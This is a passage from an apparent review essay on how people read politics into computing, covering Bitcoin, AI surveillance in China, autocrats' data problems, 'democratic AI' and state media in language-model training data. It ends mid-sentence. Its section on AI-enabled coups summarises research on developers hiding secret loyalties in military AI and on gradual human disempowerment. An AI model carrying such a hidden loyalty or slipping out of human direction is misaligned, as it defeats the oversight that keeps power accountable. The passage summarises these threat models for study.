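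Bitcoin's design offers some support for his argument. Its rules allow only 21 million coins, so a government that adopted it as its currency could not create money to fight a depression. But proof of work does not require this limit, since Dogecoin also uses it and adds about 5 billion coins every year with no cap. Bitcoin's cap is therefore a political choice written into the software, like the choices Winner found in machine tools. The movement was also less uniform than Golumbia's subtitle suggests. May was an anarcho-capitalist, but he noted that some people on the cypherpunks' mailing list only wanted privacy and others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

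Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation says critics of Bitcoin have "financial privilege," meaning a fairly stable currency and a bank that will not close their account over their politics. In October 2020 the Feminist Coalition, a Nigerian women's group raising money for protesters against police brutality, lost access to its ordinary payment services and turned to bitcoin donations. In Belarus that year, an opposition fund sent cryptocurrency to workers who had lost their jobs for striking.

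These cases count against Golumbia's view of Bitcoin's effect on power, since the same software can help a feminist group and a tax evader. His history of the ideas behind Bitcoin could still be right, even if every user were a dissident. Dictatorships also benefit. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

People with failing currencies need instead to protect their savings, and Bitcoin serves them poorly over short periods. By early December 2026 it had lost more than 40 percent of its value in three months, partly because investors feared that AI could break its cryptography, according to *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026). The data company Chainalysis reported in 2024 that stablecoins made up about 60 percent of cryptocurrency transactions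 by value in Argentina, where prices had more than tripled in 2023. Saving in stablecoins frees Argentines from the peso but makes them depend on the American dollar and on a company that can freeze their tokens.

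## AI as a tool of central power, and the case against that view

At a debate at Stanford University in January 2018, Peter Thiel called crypto decentralizing and AI centralizing or, in more ideological terms, "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," as CTOvision quoted him. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) connects the remark with the mass collection of data that AI encourages. "Communist" here means central control and implies little about who owns the machines.

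The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument that October in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. He argued that democracies did better in the late twentieth century because they spread decisions among many people, while nobody in Moscow could process all the information that reached the center. Machine learning could reverse this, because it works better with more data, and a government that ignores privacy can put a billion people's records in one database. Centralizing information, once a handicap for dictatorships, might then become their "decisive advantage."

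Arguments like these mix three separate claims: that AI could make it cheaper to watch people, help a central office make better decisions, and let a ruler manage with fewer soldiers, officials and workers. A government might gain in one of these ways and not the others; for example, a state that watches everybody can still run its economy badly.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on surveillance comes from four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent protest, and whether police purchases then help the companies that make it. They combined three kinds of records:

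- **Unrest:** 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports located in particular prefectures (districts usually built around a city) between 2014 and 2020.
- **Purchases:** nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.
- **Innovation:** the software registrations and export deals of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

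Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder, because the places with the most unrest bought the most AI. To get around this problem, the economists used the fact that local weather, such as thunder, affects whether a city has a protest when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and more AI together with more cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought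 by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals.

The companies also gained. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, or 49 percent more. Around half of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better products, some of which the police could then buy.

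The evidence that police bought AI in response to unrest is stronger than the evidence that it worked. In two of the four versions of the main test, the estimated reduction in unrest is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI each city owned was not random, though the economists checked several other explanations, such as local wealth and past unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end before police could use language models to read a suspect's messages.

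### False alarms in the search for unknown opponents

Recognizing a known face is much easier than finding out which of a million strangers is planning a revolt. In 2019 the Moscow subway's cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI does this kind of identification well, but doubt that it can pick out dangerous people whom nobody yet suspects.

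Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It will probably find nine or ten of the threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous. The police could require a higher risk score before the system raises an alert, but they would then miss more of the threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that no amount of computing power can remove it.

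That claim is too strong. If a second system reviewed the 10,000 alerts and made independent mistakes at the same rate, only about 100 innocent people would still be flagged. Language models make this sort of review cheap. The harder problem is that two systems trained on the same poor records would probably make many of the same mistakes.

False alarms also restrain a ruler only if the people wrongly accused can cause trouble. Harari describes a Palestinian laborer in the West Bank who posted "Good morning" on Facebook beside a photograph of a bulldozer in October 2017. Translation software turned the greeting into "Hurt them," and Israeli security forces arrested him before discovering the mistake. He was detained for a while, but the error did the authorities very little harm.

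In China, errors and abuses have sometimes done the authorities more harm. During the coronavirus pandemic, a colored code on each person's phone determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from traveling to a protest over their savings. This strengthened local officials, but it also showed the public that officials could rig the codes. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest lockdowns, and on December 7 the government abruptly eased its restrictions.

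Anastasopoulos and Lian present this reversal as a typical result of controlling people by rigid digital thresholds. But the government had other strong reasons to give way, including the cost of the lockdowns and a variant that was very hard to contain. The authorities also punished some of the protesters afterward. The episode is better evidence that people can resent such a system than that its errors forced the government to retreat.

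### How fear distorts an autocrat's data

Harari's claim about central decisions depends on the center having good information. If 20 percent of a city's people opposed the government and could speak freely, software could learn from their posts what they disliked and how they expressed it. But if fear made 19 out of 20 opponents write the same praise as everybody else, only 1 percent of the population would look disloyal, and the system would learn to recognize the unusually reckless. When a crisis brought the others into the open, they might use words and arguments the system had never connected with opposition.

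More data of the same kind would not correct this. A random sample of a million people in a free city would be enough to estimate the opposition's share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An estimate based on a billion frightened people would be even more precise, but it would still be 1 percent, which is wrong.

Officials add further distortions. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that those ordered to maintain stability have a reason to hide bad news, while those ordered to be vigilant have a reason to exaggerate threats. Companies selling surveillance software may also overstate its accuracy. Soviet factory managers had similar reasons to falsify production figures, but a computer's risk score can look more objective than a manager's report.

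The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument on systems for censoring Chinese text. He found that they became less accurate as repression increased, with the largest drop during crises, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) praised him for testing specific hypotheses where Harari and the blog's own contributor had made sweeping arguments. Yang's later conference abstract, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls the difficulty the "authoritarian data problem." He also found that text from freer countries could improve a censor's software, which gives dictatorships a way to reduce the problem.

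His test concerns what people write, but Harari's best example was medical, and people can't hide their genes out of fear. If one person in ten million carries a mutation, a database of a billion people would contain about a hundred carriers, while one of a million people would probably contain none. A government that forced everyone to hand over their DNA could therefore learn things that a more respectful one could not.

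Some machines can also check what officials report. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. A ruler could use the same images to catch officials who exaggerate. So AI probably helps a central office most by measuring things people cannot easily fake, such as lighting, traffic and disease. It helps less with finding out what frightened people think, which a dictator badly needs to know.

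### Ruling with fewer people

Every ruler depends on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Replacing such people with machines that always obeyed would remove this check on rulers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of government could insist that military AI obey him personally instead of the law. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in a system before the army adopted it. A few people could also have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They would then have the work of thousands of experts without having to persuade any of them.

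A plot that needs fewer accomplices is also easier to keep secret. If each of 100 conspirators independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. With five conspirators, it is about 90 percent. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

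*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could cause people to lose power without any conspiracy. Governments have had to give some weight to ordinary people's interests because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that own the AI, and strikes would no longer threaten its income. Companies and states that kept people in important jobs would lose to competitors that did not. People might still vote, but they would have little else to bargain with, and the owners of AI could use their wealth to influence the rules. Kulveit and his colleagues think rulers would also be at risk, because they could come to depend on systems they no longer direct.

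Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because their governments also need relatively little from taxpayers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil had not made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These findings suggest that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its people. The comparison is limited, however, because even oil states need people to staff their armies and offices.

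Some rulers are already trying to rely on fewer officials. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes AI as a possible solution to an old problem for rulers, whose capable subordinates are dangerous and whose loyal ones are often incompetent. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both statements are plans, and neither shows that AI can do the work.

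AI may change government sooner by helping leaders watch their officials. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, much as Soviet ministries had resisted a network that would have exposed their figures. In democracies too, civil servants can sometimes obstruct an abuse of power because politicians cannot see everything they do. Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is removing this protection by combining records that separate offices used to hold. Depending on who uses it, the same tool can expose corrupt officials or those resisting an abuse of power.

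Gunitsky's main objection is that automation leaves a ruler dependent on a small group of engineers whose work he cannot judge. They could delay a warning or disable a camera system while a rival marched on the capital. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians," after the Roman guards who came to install and remove emperors. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from foreign companies. This dependence is a serious weakness, but it doesn't restore the check on a ruler's power that existed when soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. An engineer who betrays a dictator may only be choosing the next one, rather than protecting the public as those soldiers might.

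Governments also need people to act on what the computers find. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that police and soldiers can still shirk or change sides, however much their government sees. Events in Iran support this argument. The government installed AI-driven cameras to enforce the rule that women cover their hair, but many women kept breaking it. When millions of people joined an uprising in January 2026, the government still depended on armed men. It survived by having security forces and foreign militias shoot protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

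Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that the technology reduces the need for people. But it is far from replacing the police, and the warnings about coups concern AI that is much more capable, and much more widely used by armies, than today's.

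### Citizens with AI

AI could also make it easier for citizens to watch their government. A voter could ask an AI agent to compare a minister's promises with her record, which used to require a journalist's time and skill. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, hopes that politicians would gain less from bad arguments if such checks were easy.

Experiments give this hope some support. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot, which responded to each person's reasons for believing it. The participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theory, and a government or party could tell one to argue for a falsehood.

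AI can also help citizens write laws. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) predicts that it will make petitions and citizens' referendums cheaper and more frequent by drafting proposals and finding supporters. The article also warns that this could weaken public debate. If AI organizes a petition overnight, people lose the time to hear objections that months of meetings would have given them.

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) credit new channels of communication with helping Hungarian voters defeat a powerful incumbent, and phones and social media with helping young protesters force out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. Citizens did succeed with digital tools in these cases, but smartphones are not AI, and the results resemble the internet's earlier effects on protest. In a discussion that Truex published as *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret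 Roberts, who studied China's censors, said she expects AI to resemble social media, sometimes helping people organize and sometimes helping governments repress them.

### What "democratic AI" means

The heads of AI companies have made some of the best-known arguments for a democratic future with AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to improve health almost automatically but saw no similar reason for it to favor democracy, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to form a coalition, gain a lead in AI, and deny their adversaries the most advanced chips. The coalition would use its military strength to deter those adversaries and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. Within democracies, he hoped AI could make courts fairer and help people get public services they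 were entitled to.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that autocracies have been limited by their need for people willing to carry out cruel orders, and that AI could remove this limit. The Chinese Communist Party was his greatest concern, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies among those who might misuse the power AI could give them. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defense except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He wanted firm bans on using it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

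Amodei's strategy assumes that AI strengthens whoever has the best systems. If so, a lead held by democracies would protect democracy only while those countries remained democratic, and the race could tempt them to weaken their own safeguards. His company would also benefit if its Chinese rivals could not buy chips, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not make it wrong.

OpenAI uses the phrase "democratic AI" more freely. When it launched its OpenAI for Countries program in May 2025, it defined the phrase as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Later that month it announced the program's first partnership, with the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies without political parties.

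The partnership shows how much depends on what "democratic" describes:

- **The technology:** A model does not become democratic or authoritarian because of where its makers live. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that activists can use open models from Chinese companies, and running one on their own computers could be safer than sending private data to a company abroad. The activists would still need to worry about hidden restrictions in the model.
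- **The owner:** Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a democracy. Their users do not elect the people who decide what the models may do.
- **The owner's country:** The United States is a democracy, and its courts and voters can restrain its companies. But foreigners have no vote there. In June 2026, according to Gunitsky, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

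In practice the label mostly refers to the owner's country. That country can matter a great deal, since an independent court there may stop the government from seizing a company's data. But an Emirati citizen cannot learn from the label whether the police will use the new data center to watch him. Applying OpenAI's own definition, which includes preventing governments from amassing control, would require checking what each customer does with the system.

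AI can also serve central power in a democracy. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, discusses tools for finding people to deport from the United States, and concludes that technologies are rarely authoritarian in themselves. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, put more blame on the technical design of modern surveillance, including automated decisions with no human involved. But leaving humans out of these decisions is often a choice. China requires human review of some politically sensitive AI functions, and a democracy could require it to protect the people affected.

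### Measurements and forecasts

In a separate study of trade, Beraja and his three colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest, and that these imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. The timing does not prove that the technology caused the decline, because a government planning a crackdown has a reason to buy it.

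Feldstein and Joshi cover more countries but show less about causes. Their average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in China and Russia but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. They call AI a major cause but don't separate its effect from the effects of changes of government or older methods such as internet shutdowns.

Surveillance is therefore the only one of the three routes to central power supported by direct measurements, and most of those come from one technology in one country. The claim that AI will give autocrats better judgment is a forecast, and Yang's tests count against it where rulers need to know what people think. The warnings about coups and gradual disempowerment are also forecasts, supported only by early signs such as reduced police hiring. On the other side, experiments show that a chatbot can help a person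 reject a false belief, but nobody has yet measured whether AI makes a country more democratic.

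## Why people find their own politics in computers

Peter Thiel expected AI to strengthen central power, while others expect it to help citizens monitor their governments. People disagreed just as sharply about Soviet cybernetics, Project Cybersyn and Bitcoin. Most explanations of these disagreements concern the observers, who may read their own hopes and fears into a machine. The main rival explanation is that competition between states and companies determines how people use a machine, whatever anyone hoped.

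### One machine, many readings

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker showed that even a bicycle can have conflicting meanings. In the late nineteenth century, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled penny-farthing for its speed. Many women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when the front wheel hit a stone. Both views led to new designs. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so makers had to enlarge it to offer more speed, and one 1892 model had a 56-inch wheel. For cautious riders, makers lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back. Pinch and Bijker called this openness to different readings "interpretative flexibility."

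Computers are more open to such readings because they have no single purpose. Turkle (1980), in *Computer as Rorschach*, compared them to the inkblots psychologists use to find out what is on people's minds. People can agree that a knife is an object with a sharp edge even if they disagree about what it is for, but she found no equally simple description of a computer. If she is right, opposing groups should describe the same machine in opposite ways, each in line with what it already cared about.

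This does not explain whose interpretation prevails. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, criticized Pinch and Bijker's approach for treating social groups as equals who negotiate until they agree, although some groups never take part in the design. Most Chilean factory workers, for example, never learned that Cybersyn existed, so their opinions could not have changed it.

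### Generalizing from one property

Turkle also described hobbyists who were right about their own small computers but wrongly generalized to computers everywhere. She collected questionnaires from more than a hundred people who had owned home computers for several years, and interviewed 30 of them at length. One was an engineer who felt like "a cog" at work, where he handled small pieces of a large data system. At home he programmed his own computer and controlled every part of it. Many of these hobbyists expected a future in which people would understand how things worked and no longer depend on big government or big corporations.

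They were right about the small machines. But many teams work on a tax agency's software over many years, and eventually nobody can predict what a change to it will do. Turkle found that hobbyists tended to dismiss this problem as bad programming, even after thousands of hours at the keyboard. If this explanation is correct, forecasters will usually be right about the property they chose and wrong about the conditions they left out.

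### Funders, pictures of society and numbers

Some political descriptions of computers are sales pitches. J. C. R. Licklider stressed command and control when he dealt with the American military, and Soviet economists adopted the label "economic cybernetics" once the Party approved of cybernetics. If funding explains the politics, people should describe a technology differently when they need money from someone else. Funding explains Licklider's descriptions well but explains little about the early cypherpunks, who had no patron to please.

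Computers can also give people a picture of society that comes to seem natural. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards argued that Cold War computers encouraged Americans to imagine the world as a closed system that could be watched and controlled from the center. One of his main examples was SAGE, an air-defense network that linked radar stations to computers. By the time SAGE was fully working in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had missiles that the network could not stop, but SAGE still offered a persuasive image of central control.

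Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, argued in *Machine Dreams* (2002) that computing and military research led postwar economists to describe people and markets as information processors. Hayek had compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" in 1945, and Oskar Lange later called the market an old, slow computer. Hayek and Lange wanted opposite economic systems, so this shared view of markets cannot have determined their politics. It probably had more influence on what they argued about.

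Numbers can also protect a decision from challenge. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He found that the US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit rules under pressure from rival agencies and other critics, while French state engineers, whose position was more secure, relied more on their own judgment. If Porter is right, officials rely on numbers most when other people distrust their judgment.

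A computer can provide similar protection in ordinary work. Turkle described an airline clerk who told angry customers, "Our computer fouled up," when the airline could not honor their reservations. The clerk could sympathize with the customers without criticizing her employer, and nobody had to discuss the airline's policies. Turkle worried that complaints about computers and privacy had the same effect, since organizations had invaded people's privacy long before they had computers.

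### Whether people trust algorithms more than people

A computer protects a decision from criticism only if people accept its answers, and experiments have had mixed results on whether they do. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

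Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019. In one of their experiments, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but on average people moved 45 percent of the way toward it if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. At those rates, someone who guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would move to 159 pounds with the algorithm and 156 with the people. Experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people are, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

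Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between tasks. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task did not need to be tailored to an individual, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they preferred humans.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging AI would be more favorable than a random person judging the human alternative about 44 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no aversion. They also found that the result depended heavily on the subject matter and on what the researchers called the AI.

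These results support a limited version of Porter's argument. An official who uses a computer to forecast traffic can expect some deference, but one who uses it to decide child custody probably can't. Most of the experiments also used fixed forms of advice, such as a number or a short text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that a long conversation could help people judge an adviser's competence or mislead them through rhetoric and appeals to authority.

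### Whether people see a political slant

Projection alone does not seem to explain why people see political bias in AI, because Democrats and Republicans often see it leaning the same way. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge their slant. For 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

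The agreement between the parties suggests that they were responding to something in the answers, and the difference in strength suggests that their own politics affected how they read it. Tests of the models, including those in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), also find a left-leaning baseline.

A company's reputation poorly predicted how people judged its models. Respondents rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, as the most left-leaning after OpenAI's. They saw Google's and DeepSeek's as close to neutral. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Hall warned that an answer people see as neutral may still be factually wrong.

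What people hear about a model's politics can also change how much it influences them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT. Each person held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT had instructions to change their mind truthfully. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed people one of four screens:

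- **Control:** a blank screen.
- **General warning:** a message about bias in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct.
- **Light partisan warning:** a message that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party's side.
- **Strong partisan warning:** a similar message that also suggested a political affiliation for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from the other party.

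Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group, but by only 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, in the group that saw the strong warning. About 34 percent of the control group completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of the warned group. People who had been told the chatbot was biased wrote more and argued more, rather than simply ignoring it.

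The warning worked on both parties, although Democrats were told that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. This is good evidence that people can read opposite politics into the same machine. It also means that a politician can reduce a chatbot's political influence by attacking it as partisan, without changing the chatbot.

### Dafoe's determinist reply

Allan Dafoe argues that competition forces rivals to adopt useful machines. On his account, people can still interpret and design those machines in different ways, but he expects the uses that bring wealth or military strength to eventually be common everywhere, even if few people wanted them.

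Suppose two countries start equally rich. One rejects a machine on principle and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other adopts it and grows by 3 percent. After ten years the second country is only about 10 percent richer, and the first may think its principles are worth the lost income. After a century the second is about 2.7 times as rich and can afford a much larger army. This is why Dafoe makes scale central. A historian who studies ten years at one factory can be right that people had plenty of choice, and one who compares states over centuries can also be right that they had much less.

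Unlike projection, his argument explains why rivals with opposite beliefs so often adopt the same technology. The Soviet military built computers while Soviet writers were condemning cybernetics, Republicans soon copied the Democrats' computer methods, and China's leaders connected their country to the internet despite forecasts that it would destroy them.

Competition explains the spread of these machines better than it explains the resulting political order, since China and the United States both adopted the internet and kept very different governments. The Soviet computer network is also hard to explain by competition, because the ministries blocked it despite a powerful foreign rival and the promise of a much larger economy. A determinist could answer that the country later collapsed, but this risks making the theory impossible to refute unless someone says in advance which uses will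 bring an advantage and how soon rivals must follow.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also have political effects. Dotson (2015) examined how people come to see some technologies as unavoidable, and applied that analysis to Silicon Valley's "permissionless innovation," the idea that inventors should not need approval before trying something new. If voters think nobody can refuse a technology, they have little reason to oppose it. That is a good reason to ask who benefits from the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

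Both views appear in Schneier and Sanders's August 2026 essay, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. They imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend longer with each patient, or her managers could give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues. They argue that market incentives will decide which happens, and that society can change those incentives. But they call any pledge to scale back AI deployment futile, citing China's success with its own models, an argument close to Dafoe's.

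### The episodes compared

| Property | Order its supporters expected | Contrary reading at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast calculation | Socialism without market prices | Hayek: planners could never collect the facts they needed | Computers solve very large planning problems, but no country has replaced its markets this way |
| A national network for Soviet economic data | Efficient central planning | Ministries saw a threat to their power | The government never built it, and ministries built separate systems |
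| Rapid feedback from Chilean factories | Socialism with independent factories | The press saw "Mr. Beer's Big Brother" | Warnings came late, the telex network proved useful, and a coup ended the project |
| Simulation of voters | Scientific politics that would help Democrats | Eugene Burdick feared manipulation | Nobody showed that it changed a decision, and both parties adopted computers |
| Computers cheap enough to own | Independence from large institutions | Joseph Weizenbaum thought computers protected those institutions | People could do more alone, while a few companies came to dominate software and search |
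| Information that crosses borders easily | The end of dictatorships | A Japan Times columnist doubted that China's rulers would wait passively | China filtered the internet, though networks helped protesters elsewhere |
| Encryption and payments without a bank | A much weaker state | David Golumbia saw right-wing extremism in Bitcoin | Encryption is everywhere, but taxes have not fallen |
| AI that finds patterns in huge amounts of data | Central control, which most forecasters feared | Others expected bad data to mislead autocrats, or AI to help citizens | Facial recognition probably reduced protest in China, and the larger forecasts remain untested |

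Every row includes a contrary reading, as interpretative flexibility predicts. This is weak evidence for the idea, because almost any ambitious forecast attracts opponents. Some of these disagreements, such as the one over Hayek's objection to planning, were also about facts and did not depend on how anyone felt about computers.

The best explanation for the table is that people generalized from one property of a technology. In five rows, the technology did roughly what people said it could: computers solved huge planning problems, families bought their own machines, information crossed borders, encryption kept messages secret, and cameras recognized faces. Four of those forecasts failed, at least in part, because of something outside the technology, such as missing economic data or an employer that reports wages to the tax office. The fifth, about AI, is still open. The explanation fits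 three other cases less well, because the technology itself fell short in Cybersyn and the voter simulation, and the Soviet network was never built.

The other explanations fit fewer cases. The need to impress customers and funders fits the voter simulation, whose makers took credit for Kennedy's victory. Competition helps explain why so many of these technologies spread even where the political forecasts were wrong. Porter's argument fits the use of numbers inside the Pentagon, but the armed services soon hired their own analysts, so officials could protect a decision with numbers only until its opponents could produce different ones.

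The table can't show how often forecasts about computers fail, because it overrepresents famous failures. The historian Christopher Lasch wrote in *Chip of Fools*, his review of Turkle's book *The Second Self*, that most predictions about "postindustrial society" had already proved wrong. He may have been right, but failed predictions are also easier to remember. Suppose half of 100 forecasts come true, and historians write about 30 of the failures and five of the successes. Their readers would conclude that 86 percent of forecasts fail.

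Forecasts that come true soon seem too obvious to discuss. At congressional hearings in 1966, critics of a proposed National Data Center warned that computers would let American officials combine scattered records into a file on any citizen. Governments now routinely combine records, as China did in its Zero Trust system.

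## How political values get into language models

Arguments about the politics of earlier computers were hard to settle partly because those machines did not answer political questions. Researchers can ask a language model about taxes or abortion a thousand times, in several languages, and count the answers. This lets them measure one part of the old dispute, the values expressed in the answers, but it tells them little about who gains power from using the model.

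Political values can enter a language model's answers at several points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In preference training, developers reward the answers that raters prefer, and the raters often follow written principles. The company running the model then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on what they find. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but the company running it can rewrite the system prompt in minutes.

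### State media in the training text

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. They collected about 530,000 articles based on such scripts and 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models.

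Matches appeared in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political keywords, such as the names of Party bodies, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

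AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorized text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly.

Researchers gave Llama 2, an open model, extra pretraining on scripted articles to test whether they would change its answers. After training on 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, while the answer from a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but by less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in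 general.

Commercial models showed the pattern this would produce. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time, and found no such difference on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language if the country had less press freedom.

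The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The commercial models in the article are old, but Waight and colleagues report similar results for newer ones on their website. Other researchers have since found related patterns. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that pretraining data contains state media in 114 languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that three models' answers on subjects such as the war in Ukraine depend on the language of the question, but does not trace the differences to particular texts.

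### How preference training magnifies small differences

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly uniform answer. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

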